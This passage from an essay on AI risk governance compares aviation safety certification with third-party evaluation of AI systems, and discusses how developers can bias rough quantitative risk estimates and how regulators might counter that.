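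Aircraft manufacturers keep much of their safety analysis confidential too, but the FAA can see it and can refuse a certificate. Unlike the FAA's designees, who work for the manufacturer and have authority from the government, embedded evaluators work for someone other than the developer and have no authority to stop a release. They could still do the auditing that Touzet and colleagues propose if a regulator acted on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a suitable format, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. So far, evaluators have stated their conclusions in words, such as METR's "low", rather than as probabilities that could be compared with a numerical limit.

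### Rough estimates and the pressure to make them low

Murray and colleagues published their numbers despite the uncertainty because experts can use numbers to see exactly where they disagree. If one analyst calls a risk high and another calls it moderate, nobody can tell whether they differ over the number of attackers or the damage each could do. Touzet and colleagues add that estimates help people decide which stage of an attack to defend first and identify which tests are missing. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit also began with rough inputs.

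However, if a release depends on the result, a developer will prefer low estimates and can choose them at many points in a long multiplication. If an analyst picks a value 30 percent lower for each of four factors, the final risk falls by 76 percent. An auditor would struggle to object to any one of those choices, because experts' estimates differ by more than 30 percent. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, replacing the human experts with a language model could reduce the estimated increase more than tenfold. Touzet and colleagues also warn that people tend to trust a number more when it looks precise. Boeing's calculation for MCAS, which had a misplaced factor of 1/1000, is an example from an industry with far better data.

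A regulator could make this harder by having developers commit to their scenarios, tests and estimation method before they see any results. It could also let auditors choose the experts, and compare the high end of the range, rather than the average, with the limit. None of these steps would reveal a pathway that everyone had overlooked.

Rough estimates are therefore more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁶ per year and analysts estimate the risk at 10⁻³, give or take a factor of a hundred. Even the low end of that range, 10⁻⁵, is ten times the limit, so they can reject the system. If they had estimated 10⁻⁷ with the same uncertainty, the range would extend up to 10⁻⁵, and they could not say whether the system passed. With an estimate of 10⁻⁹, the whole range would fall below the limit, but that result would be reliable only if the analysts had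 included every important pathway, since each one they missed would add to the total.
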